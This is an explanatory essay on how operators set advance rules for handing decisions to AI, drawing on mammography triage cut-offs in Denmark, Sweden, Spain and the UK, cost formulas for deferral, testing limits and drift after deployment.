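# Can operators know in advance which situations warrant handing decisions to AI?

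## What does it mean to decide in advance when an AI should decide?

Organisations that use AI usually decide beforehand, rather than case by case, whether the machine or a person should make a decision. They sort situations into classes and set how people and AI will divide the work in each. Breast cancer screening in the Capital Region of Denmark, which includes Copenhagen, works this way. The region offers women aged 50 to 69 a mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) every two years, and until November 2021 two radiologists read every one. *Early Indicators of the Impact of Using AI in Mammography Screening* (Lauritzen, Lillholm and colleagues, 2024) describes how the region then used software to give each examination a risk score. From 18 November 2021, one radiologist read scans that scored 5 or less, and two radiologists, who could also see the software's assessment, read those that scored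 higher. On 3 May 2022 the cut-off rose to 7.

The programme chose how many radiologists should look at a scan when it fixed the cut-off, before any of the women affected had come in. The software's score determines how much human attention a scan gets, but a radiologist always makes the final decision on cancer. In *Experience with introduction of AI in Breast Cancer Screening*, Vejborg (2026), who heads the programme, counts the software as first reader of the low-scoring scans and the radiologist as second. Disagreements go to a consensus list.

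Most of the vocabulary applies to this case. The screening programme is the *operator*, the person or organisation that deploys an automated system and sets how much it may decide. Single reading and double reading are two *regimes*, each a class of situations in which people and machine divide decisions in the same way. The low-scoring scans and the rest also form *risk tiers*, levels of expected harm that determine which safeguards or how much human review a case gets. The cut-off is an *operating threshold*, the score at which an AI's output moves a case from one tier to another.

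Two operators can use the same software but set different thresholds. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report a randomised trial in southern Sweden that used Transpara 1.7.0, the version the Danish programme also used at first. They sent scans with scores of 1 to 9 to one radiologist and only those with a score of 10 to two. So in the spring of 2022, a scan with a score of 8 would have gone to two radiologists in Copenhagen but one in Malmö.

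The score's makers calibrated its ten-level scale so that about a tenth of screening examinations land on each level. A 7 therefore ranks a scan against other scans and does not give a probability of cancer. If a clinic's patients or X-ray machines differ from those used in the calibration, the same cut-off will pick out a different share of women. *Drift* is a change in the cases, equipment, users or system after deployment that makes earlier test results less applicable. The software can change too. Vejborg reports that the Danish programme had moved from version 1.7.0 to version 2.1.0-B by February 2026. Somebody has to check whether a cut-off chosen for the old version still picks out much the same women under the new one.

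Two more terms come from transport. An *automation mode* is a setting that determines which tasks a machine performs and which are left to the person. With cruise control, for example, the car holds its speed and the driver steers. An *operational design domain*, or ODD, is the set of conditions in which an automated system is designed to work. The British Standards Institution (BSI) glossary entry *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) includes geography, time of day and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features among these conditions. Because an ODD describes the car's surroundings rather than its settings, a car can be in its automated mode while outside its ODD.

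### Deciding a case and deciding who decides

A radiologist who looks at a scan and calls the woman back for more tests is deciding one case. Setting the cut-off is a second-order decision, which *Second-Order Decisions* (Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit, 1998) defines as choosing a strategy before a situation arises, in order to avoid an ordinary decision later or make it easier. Such strategies include always buckling the children into the back seat, even on short rides, and asking a wise friend.

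A decision can be right at one of the two levels and wrong at the other. In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) imagine a hiker at a fork in a foggy trail, with a thunderstorm on the way. An AI tool correctly identifies the left path as shorter and recommends it, but that path has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and suffers a head injury. The mistake was to ask only which path was shortest, when the hiker could also have waited or turned back. Benk and Sokol class following an AI's recommendation as a form of delegating, and they complain that researchers studying AI advice mostly ask whether the delegate deserved trust. An operator could make a similar mistake with medical scans. Even if software ranked every scan exactly as well as its makers promised, one reader might still be too few for those with low scores.

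Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit sort second-order strategies into several kinds, and four of them matter here.

- A *rule* does nearly all the work in advance and leaves little to judge on the spot.
- A *presumption* tells people to act on an assumption until someone shows that it fails.
- A *standard*, such as a ban on "excessive" speed, leaves much of the work for later. A company policy of using AI "where appropriate" is a standard.
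- A *delegation* passes the decision to somebody else.

Real arrangements mix these. The Danish one is a rule for sorting scans, with a partial delegation to software inside it.

When information is missing, a person can still act on a presumption, but they can't apply a rule with exceptions until they know whether an exception applies. In the Swedish trial, the software sometimes failed to process an examination, and those scans got the standard double reading. In effect, the presumption was two readers unless the software gave a score of 9 or less. If the protocol had said only "one reader for 1 to 9, two for 10", the staff would have had no instruction for a scan without a score.

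Strategies also differ in when they require effort. In a later chapter also titled *Second-Order Decisions*, Sunstein (2023) calls rules "High-Low" because they take a lot of thought beforehand and little at the time. Delegation is "Low-High" because the person delegating thinks little about the substance beforehand and most of the work comes later, possibly for someone else. Handing a class of decisions to AI is closer to High-Low when done carefully, though it can look like Low-High because the machine does the work. Before the Danish programme went live, Vejborg and colleagues used 114,421 past examinations, each already read by two radiologists, to simulate a different division of labour. In the main simulation, the software alone read the lowest-risk scans and directly recalled the women with the highest scores. The programme then adopted a more cautious approach, in which a radiologist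 read every scan and the software did not recall women directly.

One reason to decide in advance is that human attention is scarce. The Danish programme's target group is about 220,000 women, and each of the two readings takes up to three minutes. Lång and colleagues note that many countries are short of breast radiologists. Vejborg says the main goal of the Danish change is to reduce the radiologists' workload while keeping the quality indicators stable.

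Speed matters more in other fields. A car on a motorway travels about 30 metres every second, which leaves no time to decide whether the driver or the AI should brake.

Rules also make decisions more consistent. Sunstein notes that heads of organisations with many employees and high turnover want rules so that performance stays uniform. In the Danish programme, any of 19 senior radiologists might be the single reader, and without a common cut-off each could judge differently which scans needed a second reader. Sunstein adds that the need to plan can favour rules even if deciding on the spot would be accurate and effortless. A clinic, for example, has to know roughly how many readings to staff for.

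Accountability is the most ambiguous of the reasons. Hill (2026), in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, separates authority, which is permission to commit an organisation to something, from accountability, which is the duty to explain oneself to a body that can ask questions and judge the answers. Authority can rest in a policy that someone approved earlier, so an inspector who sees a written cut-off can ask who chose 7 and on what evidence. But advance arrangements can also shift blame. Sunstein observes that legislators sometimes pass a vague standard and leave the details to an agency, knowing that the agency will take the criticism. An operator could likewise leave the details to a software supplier. Hill describes a less visible failure, in which assumptions and doubts are lost as an analysis passes from specialists to the executive who signs. A director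 could approve a cut-off without learning which patients or machines the testers had used.

Rules set in advance also lead to mistakes because they are typically what Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit call overinclusive and underinclusive, meaning they cover some cases they shouldn't and miss others they should. For example, a ban on dogs in restaurants also keeps out a police officer's bomb-sniffing German Shepherd. Whether a rule is justified depends on whether the effort it saves outweighs the harm from its errors.

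### What gets sorted in five fields

Medical triage is one of the settings where people sort in advance, and what they sort varies more than the common talk of "risk levels" suggests.

In aviation, US manufacturers of large aircraft classify possible failures in advance. They use Federal Aviation Administration guidance, *AC 25.1309-1B*, which has five classes of failure condition (no safety effect, minor, major, hazardous and catastrophic). The class determines how deep the safety analysis has to go. Pilots make a separate kind of classification in flight, when they choose among the automation modes that the designers provided.

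In automated driving, the developer specifies in advance the conditions under which the vehicle may drive itself, called the operational design domain (ODD). The vehicle should be able to tell whether it is inside the ODD, according to Thorn, Kimmel and Chaka (2018) in *A Framework for Automated Driving System Testable Cases and Scenarios*, a report for the US road safety agency. They also point out that the limits are hard to define. "No heavy rain" is easy to write, but rain varies continuously, and the car has to judge how heavy it is. Regulators are still starting to require a description of the ODD. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of draft United Nations rules, lists what a manufacturer would have to set out: geographic limits, road types and speed limits, weather and lighting, and other road users.

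AI laboratories sort whole models, and most have relied on tests of what a model can do. A *capability threshold* is the level of ability at which a laboratory's policy requires stronger safeguards. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) instead describes tiers that combine how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. In its illustration, a 1% chance of serious harm might be acceptable and a 5% chance unacceptable. Caputo and colleagues want models sorted again at defined points, from before the main training run until after release. They value tiers partly because a company must say beforehand what it would find unacceptable, although they note that, without regulation, companies choose the levels themselves.

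The newest case is the AI agent, a system that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. Here people sort actions by whether they need approval. For example, a user may let an agent read files freely but require it to ask before deleting one or spending money.

| Field | What is sorted | Who sorts it | When | What the label changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical triage | Scans, by risk score | The screening programme sets the cut-off; software scores each scan | Cut-off before use; score after each scan | One radiologist or two |
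| Aircraft | Possible failures, by severity | The manufacturer, with the regulator checking | During design | Depth of the safety analysis |
| Driving | Roads, weather, speeds, traffic | The developer writes the ODD; the vehicle checks it | ODD before sale; checks during the drive | Whether the system may drive |
| Laboratory releases | AI models, by ability or expected harm | The AI company | Repeatedly, from before training to after release | Safeguards, and whether release goes ahead |
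| Agent permissions | Actions, such as deleting a file | The user or the user's employer | Before or during a task | Whether the agent acts alone or asks first |

Setting the rule for which cases an AI should decide is a separate job from applying that rule to each case, and different parties often do the two jobs. In screening and driving, the system does much of the applying, so the operator depends on it both to do its task and to identify which cases it should handle.

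### Three ways to end up in the wrong regime

*Regime misclassification* means handling a situation under the wrong regime. It happens in three ways, and a shrunken jumper can illustrate all of them.

Suppose a household washes whites at 60 degrees and colours at 30. A white wool jumper goes in with the whites and shrinks. Everyone followed the rule, but it sorted by colour when it should have sorted by fabric. This is a *wrong boundary*: the line between regimes is in the wrong place, so people mishandle cases even when they follow it. Telling the family to be more careful would not help, because following the rule more strictly would shrink more jumpers. Somebody has to redraw the line, and to do that they need to know how cases on both sides turned out.

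Now suppose the household does sort by fabric, but the jumper's label has worn off and someone takes it for cotton. The line is right but the jumper is on the wrong side of it, which is a *wrong placement*. The remedy is better information about the item, or a second look at doubtful ones. Screening software can misplace a scan for a similar reason. Vejborg notes that the Danish system, unlike the radiologists, had no earlier images for comparison, so a spot that is suspicious mainly because it is new could get a low score.

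In the last version, the jumper is in the right pile, but the person loading the machine believes it is set to the wool programme when the previous user left it on cotton. This is *mode confusion*, in which a person is wrong about which mode is active or what that mode does. *Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter of the book *Behind Human Error*, treats the resulting slip as a joint breakdown of person and machine. The slip requires both a user who has lost track of the mode and a device that responds differently to the same input depending on its mode, so it could not happen with a washing machine that had only one programme.

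A clearer display helps, as does a machine that returns to a safe default after each wash, but neither prevents every mode problem. *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems*, a NASA paper prompted partly by airline accidents, attributes these problems to people misidentifying the current mode, not understanding what it is doing, or being unable to predict what will follow. Someone who reads "wool" correctly on the dial may still not know that this machine's wool programme ends with a fast spin, and would need either training or a simpler machine.

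The three errors are hard to tell apart because they produce the same result. Imagine that a screening programme with a cut-off of 7 later finds cancers among women whose scans went to one reader. The obvious response is to lower the cut-off to 5, which may be a good one if most of those scans had scores of 6 and 7. If they had scores of 1 and 2, the lower cut-off would add thousands of second readings without sending any of those scans to a second radiologist. The fault would more likely be in the scoring, perhaps after a change of X-ray equipment. The single readers may also have worked quickly because they thought a colleague would see the same scans. The programme could then change what readers see on their screens and keep the same cut-off and software. The Swedish trial guarded against this mistake by using separate worklists for single and double reading and displaying the risk score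 for every scan.

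## When is an advance rule for handing over decisions sound?

Whether to hand a class of cases to AI is partly a question of cost, and four numbers are enough for a first answer. Let *p* be the share of cases the AI gets wrong, *h* the share a person gets wrong, *L* the cost of an error and *c* the cost of having a person decide one case. If the AI decides, the expected cost per case is *pL*. If a person decides, it is *hL* + *c*. Handing over is cheaper when *pL* is less than *hL* + *c*, and dividing both sides by *L* gives the rule:

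*p* < *h* + *c*/*L*

Suppose an error costs £1,000, a person's time costs £5 per case, and people err in 2% of cases. The limit on the AI's error rate is then 2% plus 0.5% (£5 divided by £1,000), or 2.5%. Over 1,000 cases, people would make 20 mistakes costing £20,000 and use £5,000 of working time, for a total of £25,000. An AI that erred in 2.5% of cases would make 25 mistakes, which would also cost £25,000. An AI with an error rate between 2% and 2.5% would therefore be less accurate than people but cheaper.

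Higher stakes shrink that allowance. If an error cost only £50, the limit would be 12%. If it cost £1 million, *c*/*L* would be almost zero and the limit would be barely above 2%, so the choice would depend almost entirely on who errs less often, and the high stakes alone would not favour the person.

For simplicity, the formula treats every error as equally harmful. In cancer screening, a missed tumour is far worse than a needless recall, so an operator would need to multiply the rate of each kind of error by its harm and add the results.

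### From the reject option to learning to defer

The calculation has a long history in pattern recognition. In 1957 and 1970 C. K. Chow, who studied how machines recognise printed characters, worked out when a machine should decline to answer (the *reject option*). Hellman and Raviv (1970) restate his result in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*. The machine should reject a case when its chance of being wrong exceeds a fixed limit, which depends on how bad an error is compared with a rejection. In the notation above, the machine answers when *p*, now the chance of error on one particular case, is below *c*/*L*, which is 0.5% in the example.

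Chow's limit is stricter than 2.5% because it leaves out the mistakes of whoever handles the rejected case and instead gives each rejection a fixed penalty. The rule also assumes that the true probability of each possible answer is known, whereas real systems estimate it from data. In their survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) conclude that Chow's rule is not appropriate for such estimates. They prefer to set the threshold from the system's measured rates of true and false positives.

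In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) describe *learning to defer*, in which a model learns both how to answer and when to pass a case to a person, taking into account how well the person is likely to do. They prove that the reject option is the special case in which the person's expected loss is the same every time. In the example, a person costs the same on every case, £5 in time and £20 in expected errors, so Chow's rule with a rejection cost of £25 gives 25/1,000, the same 2.5% as before.

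People's error rates usually vary from case to case. Madras and colleagues imagine a model that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, but does badly on the kind that lacks pigment. If the doctor is even worse at spotting that kind, the patient is better off with the model's uncertain answer, even though a cautious designer would have the model pass those cases to the doctor.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, show that when all errors are equally bad and asking the person carries no penalty, the best policy defers when the person is at least as likely as the model to be right. They also allow for a penalty for asking, which turns the policy into a case-by-case version of the formula above. The method doesn't require knowing the person's error rate beforehand, but it does need a sample of past cases with both the correct answer and the person's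 decision, and future cases must resemble past ones. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) extends the method to several experts, but states that its analysis does not cover changes in the experts' behaviour or limits on their availability.

### How a good average can hide a bad group

An operator who decides in advance usually decides for a whole tier of cases, so *p* is an average over the tier. Suppose that 95% of the cases in a tier are ordinary and the AI errs on 0.5% of them. The other 5% are difficult, and the AI errs on 10.5% of those, so *p* is 1%. The table gives the expected costs for 1,000 cases, using the same £1,000 per error, £5 per review and 2% human error rate.

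| Cases | AI error rate | Cost if the AI decides | Cost if a person decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950 ordinary | 0.5% | £4,750 | £23,750 |
| 50 difficult | 10.5% | £5,250 | £1,250 |
| All 1,000 | 1.0% | £10,000 | £25,000 |

The tier's average error rate is well below the 2.5% limit, and handing over the whole tier saves £15,000 compared with having people decide everything. But the AI's error rate on the 50 difficult cases is more than four times the limit, and keeping those cases with people would save another £4,000. The operator has drawn the tier's boundary in the wrong place but can't tell this from the average.

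Now suppose the difficult group grows from 5% to 20% of the tier, perhaps because a clinic starts taking referrals from another hospital. The average error rate rises to 2.5% and the tier no longer passes, even though the AI's error rate on each kind of case is the same as before. If the operator retested the AI on the original mix of cases, its error rate would still be 1%.

The table assumes that people err on 2% of the difficult cases too. If they erred on 12% of them, the limit for that group would be 12.5% and the AI should keep the cases, as in the melanoma example. An operator therefore needs to know how accurate people are on the cases that are hard for the AI, which can't be determined from their overall accuracy.

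### Four conditions for a rule that lasts

Each number in the formula can be wrong at the start or go out of date. For an advance rule to stay sound, the operator must be able to see beforehand the features that separate safe cases from risky ones, and the AI's error rates must be measured on similar cases. People must also behave as the operator assumed, and the costs must stay roughly stable.

Visibility comes first because the operator can treat the difficult 5% differently only if something identifies them before anyone decides. Sometimes nothing in the data does. Hendrickx and colleagues describe cases that match on every recorded feature but have different correct answers. More training examples of the same kind would not separate them, though recording another feature might. In other settings, the information exists but is not available to the sorting software. The Danish screening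 system, for example, had no earlier images for comparison.

A test of error rates on similar cases, however large, has to include enough of the cases that could cause trouble, and it has to measure the AI by itself. *Minimal Oversight* (Azevedo, 2026), a mathematical treatment of delegation to AI, describes a problem called masking, in which reviewers correct the AI's work before anyone counts the errors. In a worked example, the AI is right about 67% of the time and reviewers catch 70% of its mistakes, so about 90% of the finished work is correct. If an operator saw the 90% figure and removed the reviewers, accuracy would fall to about 67%.

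People's accuracy also changes, sometimes within hours. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms at workshops. Their specificity, the share of healthy women correctly cleared, fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. Among people paid to label simple images, the paper identifies nine whose accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points between the first and second halves of a session. All nine had passed the attention checks. When people tire, *h* rises and so does the limit, so a rule that was right early in the day may later leave too many cases with people.

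The rule can change *h*. If the AI takes the easy cases, people are left with a harder mix than the one the operator measured them on, so they will probably make mistakes more often.

The cost of review depends on how busy the reviewers are. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), a study of language models that pass cases to experts with limited time, treats the cost of deferring as varying with the state of the system. Suppose a backlog raises the cost of one more review from £5 to £30, because everyone behind it in the queue waits longer. The limit in the example then doubles to 5%. An operator who stuck to 2.5% would keep sending reviewers cases that the AI should decide. The cost of an error can also change, for instance if a later check that used to catch mistakes disappears.

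The formula does not fit decisions where nobody can list the possible outcomes or say how bad each would be. Benk and Sokol call these large-world problems, and note that Leonard Savage, a founder of modern decision theory, thought it "ridiculous" to apply expected-utility reasoning to them. One example is deciding whether a company should enter a new market, where any figure for *p* would be mostly made up. Deciding whether a mammogram shows cancer is fairly close to a small-world problem, because the options are known and the answer usually emerges later.

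### What a clean record can prove

Even in a well-defined problem, *p* is hard to measure when failures are rare. Suppose an AI has handled *n* independent cases without a failure. If its true failure rate were *q*, the chance of this record would be (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The highest rate compatible with the record, at the usual 95% standard, makes this chance 5%. That rate is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

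Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who read reports of operations with no complications, or who had not yet had a disaster themselves. The approximation works when there are more than about 30 cases.

By this rule, 120 clean cases are just enough to show that an AI meets the 2.5% limit in the example. A thousand clean cases bring the upper bound down to 0.3%. But only about 50 of those thousand would be difficult, and the bound for them alone is 6%, well above the limit. An operator worried about a small group has to test that group separately.

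Rare disasters require far more testing. Suppose a failure would cost £10 million, a review still costs £5, and people practically never cause such a failure. The limit on the AI's failure rate is then one in 2 million, and the operator would need 6 million clean cases to show that the AI meets it. If people cause the disaster once in 100,000 cases, the limit is slightly above that rate, and the operator would need just under 300,000 clean cases. Few operators can run that many realistic tests before using a system, so most need some other ground for confidence, such as a physical limit on what the system can do or a second safeguard that fails for different reasons.

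The cases also have to be independent. A thousand variations on one test scenario provide far less evidence than a thousand separate scenarios. An AI agent's errors may come in clusters. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) found in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* that recent errors help to predict further ones.

Treating an upper bound as a best estimate can lead to bad decisions. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious bounds may backfire in later decision calculations. Suppose an AI makes no errors in 100 cases and a person makes two. The AI's upper bound is 3%, which is over the 2.5% limit, so the person keeps the work. But the limit was based on the person's observed rate of 2%, and by the same 95% standard the person's true rate could be as high as about 6%, so the operator has counted uncertainty against the AI only. *Estimating Risk when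 Zero Events have been Observed* similarly warns that decision makers who use the rule of three may mix methods and end up with incoherent comparisons.

### Is human review the safe default?

A person who reviews every case can catch the AI's errors but can also overrule its correct answers. Keeping a reviewer on every case is therefore not necessarily the safe choice when the evidence is thin, because it can do more harm than waste some time.

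Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), which re-examines these results, reports that the outcome depended on whether the person or the AI was stronger. The combination beat both by 0.46 when the person was stronger, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was stronger.

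*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of the field, gives an example in which the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and the two together 69%. Adding a person to the AI raised the error rate from 27% to 31% and also took up the person's time.

These experiments dated from 2020 to 2023 and mostly used older kinds of AI. The problem might also be fading. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human oversight of AI, points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect in either direction among its studies from 2022 and 2023.

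The newer evidence does not support that hope. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to search, read and extract data. As of October 2026 it covered 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone, this time by 0.53 standard deviations, but again did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, this time by 0.35.

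The second figure is less reliable than the first. It rests on only 171 results, because most experiments never tested the AI alone, and those results vary widely across experiments. Picking the better performer after seeing the scores also biases the comparison slightly against the team, since the higher score is partly due to luck. And the experiments measure average performance, so they are of little use for judging a reviewer whose main value is to stop one catastrophe in 100,000 cases. Still, the findings of two largely separate sets of studies agree, which is enough to conclude that adding a person can do harm.

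In the 2026 analysis, teams of people and AI did better relative to the stronger partner alone when they divided the work, for example by handling different sub-tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this finding as exploratory, since those experiments may have differed in other ways. The result is at least encouraging for operators who sort cases in advance, because sorting is one way of dividing the work.

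The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Groups that combined medical professionals and AI systems were more accurate than professionals alone or AI systems alone, because people and machines made different mistakes that cancelled out. The result may be so much better than the average experiment's because pooling several diagnoses is a different task from approving or rejecting an existing answer.

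An operator should therefore estimate *r*, the share of decisions that are still wrong after a person has reviewed the AI's answers, rather than assume that review removes all errors. Review is worth its cost when *r* is below *p* − *c*/*L*. For the tier in which the AI errs in 1% of cases, reviewers would have to bring the rate below 0.5%, which means removing more than half of the AI's errors without adding new ones. Reviewing a sample of cases also supplies data for statistical monitoring, a benefit this calculation leaves out.

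### Fixed rules and case-by-case deferral

If tiers hide difficult groups, an operator could instead use a deferral system, which is software that decides whether the AI or a person handles each case. In the worked example, a good deferral system would pick out the difficult 5% without anyone having described them, and cut the cost from £10,000 to £6,000. Such a system can also respond to changes in the person. Mou and colleagues gave theirs a running record of whether the person's recent answers were right, so that it could pass on fewer cases as the person tired. In tests on image recognition, chest X-rays and hate speech, it was more accurate than ordinary learning to defer, although the experts were simulated. In real use, the system could learn how accurate the person currently is only from the cases it passes on, and only after somebody has checked the answers.

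A fixed rule such as the Danish cut-off is cruder than deferral but easier to inspect. With deferral, one of two cases that look alike to a manager may go to the AI and the other to a person, for reasons that are hard to reconstruct.

The more serious objection is that most deferral systems rely on the AI's own confidence. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish two reasons for an AI not to decide a case itself. The case may be ambiguous, lying between two possible answers, or novel, resembling nothing in the training data. Many common models, including standard neural networks, learn where to draw the line between answers but not which kinds of case they have seen before. They can detect ambiguity and still give a confident wrong answer to something new. If the difficult 5% were novel, the system would leave them to the AI, which would still make errors in 10.5% of them.

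A confidence score doesn't have to be an accurate probability to be useful for deferral. It only has to fall on the correct side of the threshold, and often a good ranking is enough. However, a single threshold works well only if the scores are equally reliable for every kind of case. An operator can set different thresholds for different kinds, but this requires more data and knowing what the kinds are.

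Training the AI first and adding deferral afterwards can also lose some of the benefit of deferral. Mozannar and Sontag give an example with two groups of cases, where the person makes no mistakes on the larger group. A simple model trained to handle both groups does badly on both. If the designers train the model and the deferral rule together, the rule can send the larger group to the person, and the model can concentrate on the smaller one.

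An operator can depend less on the AI's confidence by putting a separate filter in front of the AI to compare each case with the training data and send unfamiliar ones to a person. Such a filter works with any AI, but it can't learn from the AI's mistakes, so it will miss familiar-looking cases that the AI tends to get wrong. Hendrickx and colleagues describe combining filters so that a case goes to a person if any filter flags it. An operator could also exclude types of cases that the tests never covered. Every extra filter sends more work to people, which lengthens the queue and raises *c*. The operator still has to set each filter's limit from past cases, so deferral can also go wrong when the cases, the people or the costs change.

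## Do the risk tiers used in medical AI triage stay valid after deployment?

Medical AI involves two kinds of risk tier, and either can be wrong even when the other looks right. A regulator assigns the device to a class, usually before it goes on sale, and the device assigns each patient to a tier every time it runs. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts medical devices into Class I, II or III, from low to high risk, and the class largely determines what the manufacturer must show before selling one. A patient's tier determines things like how many radiologists read her scan. The best evidence on whether patient tiers stay valid comes from breast screening, where programmes see the same women every few years and can learn which of them developed cancer.

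### Two trials in which the tiers worked

In MASAI, the Swedish trial described earlier, a second radiologist read only the scans that scored above 9. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this arrangement or to the usual two readers without AI. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the main result in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. They counted *interval cancers*, which are cancers that screening does not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of a woman's last one. If single reading missed cancers, many of them should appear in this count.

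The AI group had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women and the control group had 1.76 (roughly 82 women and 93 women), a ratio of 0.88 with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept a rate up to 20% higher than normal. The AI arrangement narrowly met that standard, since the upper end of the interval was 18% higher. The result does not show that AI reduces interval cancers, because the interval includes a ratio of 1. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Radiologists in the AI group also had 44% less reading to do, according to The ASCO Post's *Randomized trial shows AI supported mammography improves sensitivity*.

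These results reflect the combined effect of triage and the software's highlighting of suspicious spots for the radiologists. The highlighting could have raised sensitivity enough to hide some harm from single reading, so the trial doesn't show whether 9 was the right cut-off. Kristina Lång, the trial's senior researcher, explained in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* that the team can run the same software on the control group's scans. Comparing low-scoring scans that had one reader with low-scoring scans that had two would be a more direct test.

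The Spanish AITIC trial, reported in *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (Elías-Cabot et al., 2026), applied two strategies to the same 31,301 women. In one, two radiologists read every scan without AI. In the other, scans the software rated low-risk counted as normal with no radiologist reading them, and two radiologists read the rest with the software's help. The AI strategy cut the radiologists' workload by 63.6% and found 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 6.3 without AI.

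The AI approach also recalled more women for further tests, raising the recall rate from 4.8% to 5.5%, according to Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. This was a relative increase of 14.8%, and the researchers could not show that it stayed within the margin they had set. The extra recalls came from ordinary two-dimensional mammograms. With tomosynthesis, a form of mammography that builds a three-dimensional image, both recall and detection stayed about the same.

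Because two radiologists read every scan in parallel, the Spanish team could see when the radiologists found a cancer in a scan the software had called low-risk. In routine use, nobody would read that scan. The cancer would surface months or years later, when the woman felt a lump or came for her next screening, and until then the low-risk tier would appear to contain no cancers. Parallel reading can't reveal a cancer that the radiologists and the software both missed. MASAI's interval cancers reveal those misses, but they take two years to collect.

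A higher detection rate does not rule out missing cancers in the low-risk tier that human readers would have found, either. One extra cancer detected per 1,000 women comes to about 31 in the whole Spanish trial. That could be a gain of 31 with no losses, or a gain of 40 in the scans that people read and a loss of nine in those they didn't.

Other studies suggest how many cancers such a tier might contain. In *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading*, where two radiologists read every examination, the low-risk tier held 7,917 of 11,998 examinations and one of the 108 cancers. An older study, *Identifying normal mammograms in a large screening population using artificial intelligence*, was less reassuring. If radiologists had skipped every scan with a score of 5 or less, they would have saved about half the reading and missed seven cancers, 10.3% of the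 total. A panel of radiologists judged six of the seven to be clearly visible. Skipping only scans with scores of 1 and 2 would have missed no cancers but saved just 19% of the reading.

### A cut-off that failed within weeks

A cut-off can also fail because it was set before the scans were taken. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested a Google system that reads mammograms on its own and decides whether to recall each woman. They first ran it on 115,973 past examinations from five UK screening services, mostly from 2016. It caught 54.1% of the cancers, against 43.7% for the first human reader, and its specificity was slightly lower (94.3% against 95.2%). Both sensitivities look low because the researchers counted every cancer that appeared within 39 months, including many that nobody had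 spotted on the original scan.

The team then ran the system on live cases at two London services, with 12 sites between them, from November 2023 to February 2024. Its decisions did not affect anyone's care. This practice, called *silent running*, lets an operator see how a system behaves before patients depend on it.

The researchers had chosen a cut-off for each service using the 2016 data. After about two weeks, they found that the AI would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. They had planned for the AI's rate to exceed the first reader's by no more than two percentage points, so they changed the cut-offs. In the following weeks, the AI's recall rates were 6.7% and 10%, and the human rate was 4.7% at both services. The first service just met the target, but the second was still well outside it.

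The AI's ability to rank the scans had barely changed. Kelly and colleagues measured this with the *area under the curve*, or AUC, which is the chance that the AI gives a randomly chosen case with cancer a higher score than a randomly chosen case without it. The AUC was 0.98 on both the old scans and the new ones. It doesn't depend on where the cut-off sits, so a hospital that monitored only the AUC would have noticed nothing while the AI flagged two or three times as many women as a radiologist did. This was a wrong boundary, and moving the line was the right kind of repair. (The new scans included only 73 cancers, so a small loss of ranking ability could have gone unnoticed.)

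Newer X-ray equipment was probably part of the reason the line had moved. In the older data, the AI recalled 10.9% of women scanned on a newer Hologic machine and 6.3% of those scanned on an earlier Hologic model. Human readers also now recalled fewer healthy women, which widened the gap between them and the AI. The mix of women varied a lot from week to week, so the new cut-off may not fully explain the lower recall rates. Kelly and colleagues expect that operators can handle moderate drift by adjusting the cut-off, but that a large change in how machines produce images may require retraining the AI.

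The researchers caught this error quickly because it produced too many recalls, which a clinic can count within days. If the scores had drifted the other way, the AI would have flagged fewer women, and that would have looked like an improvement for a long time because missed cancers take years to count.

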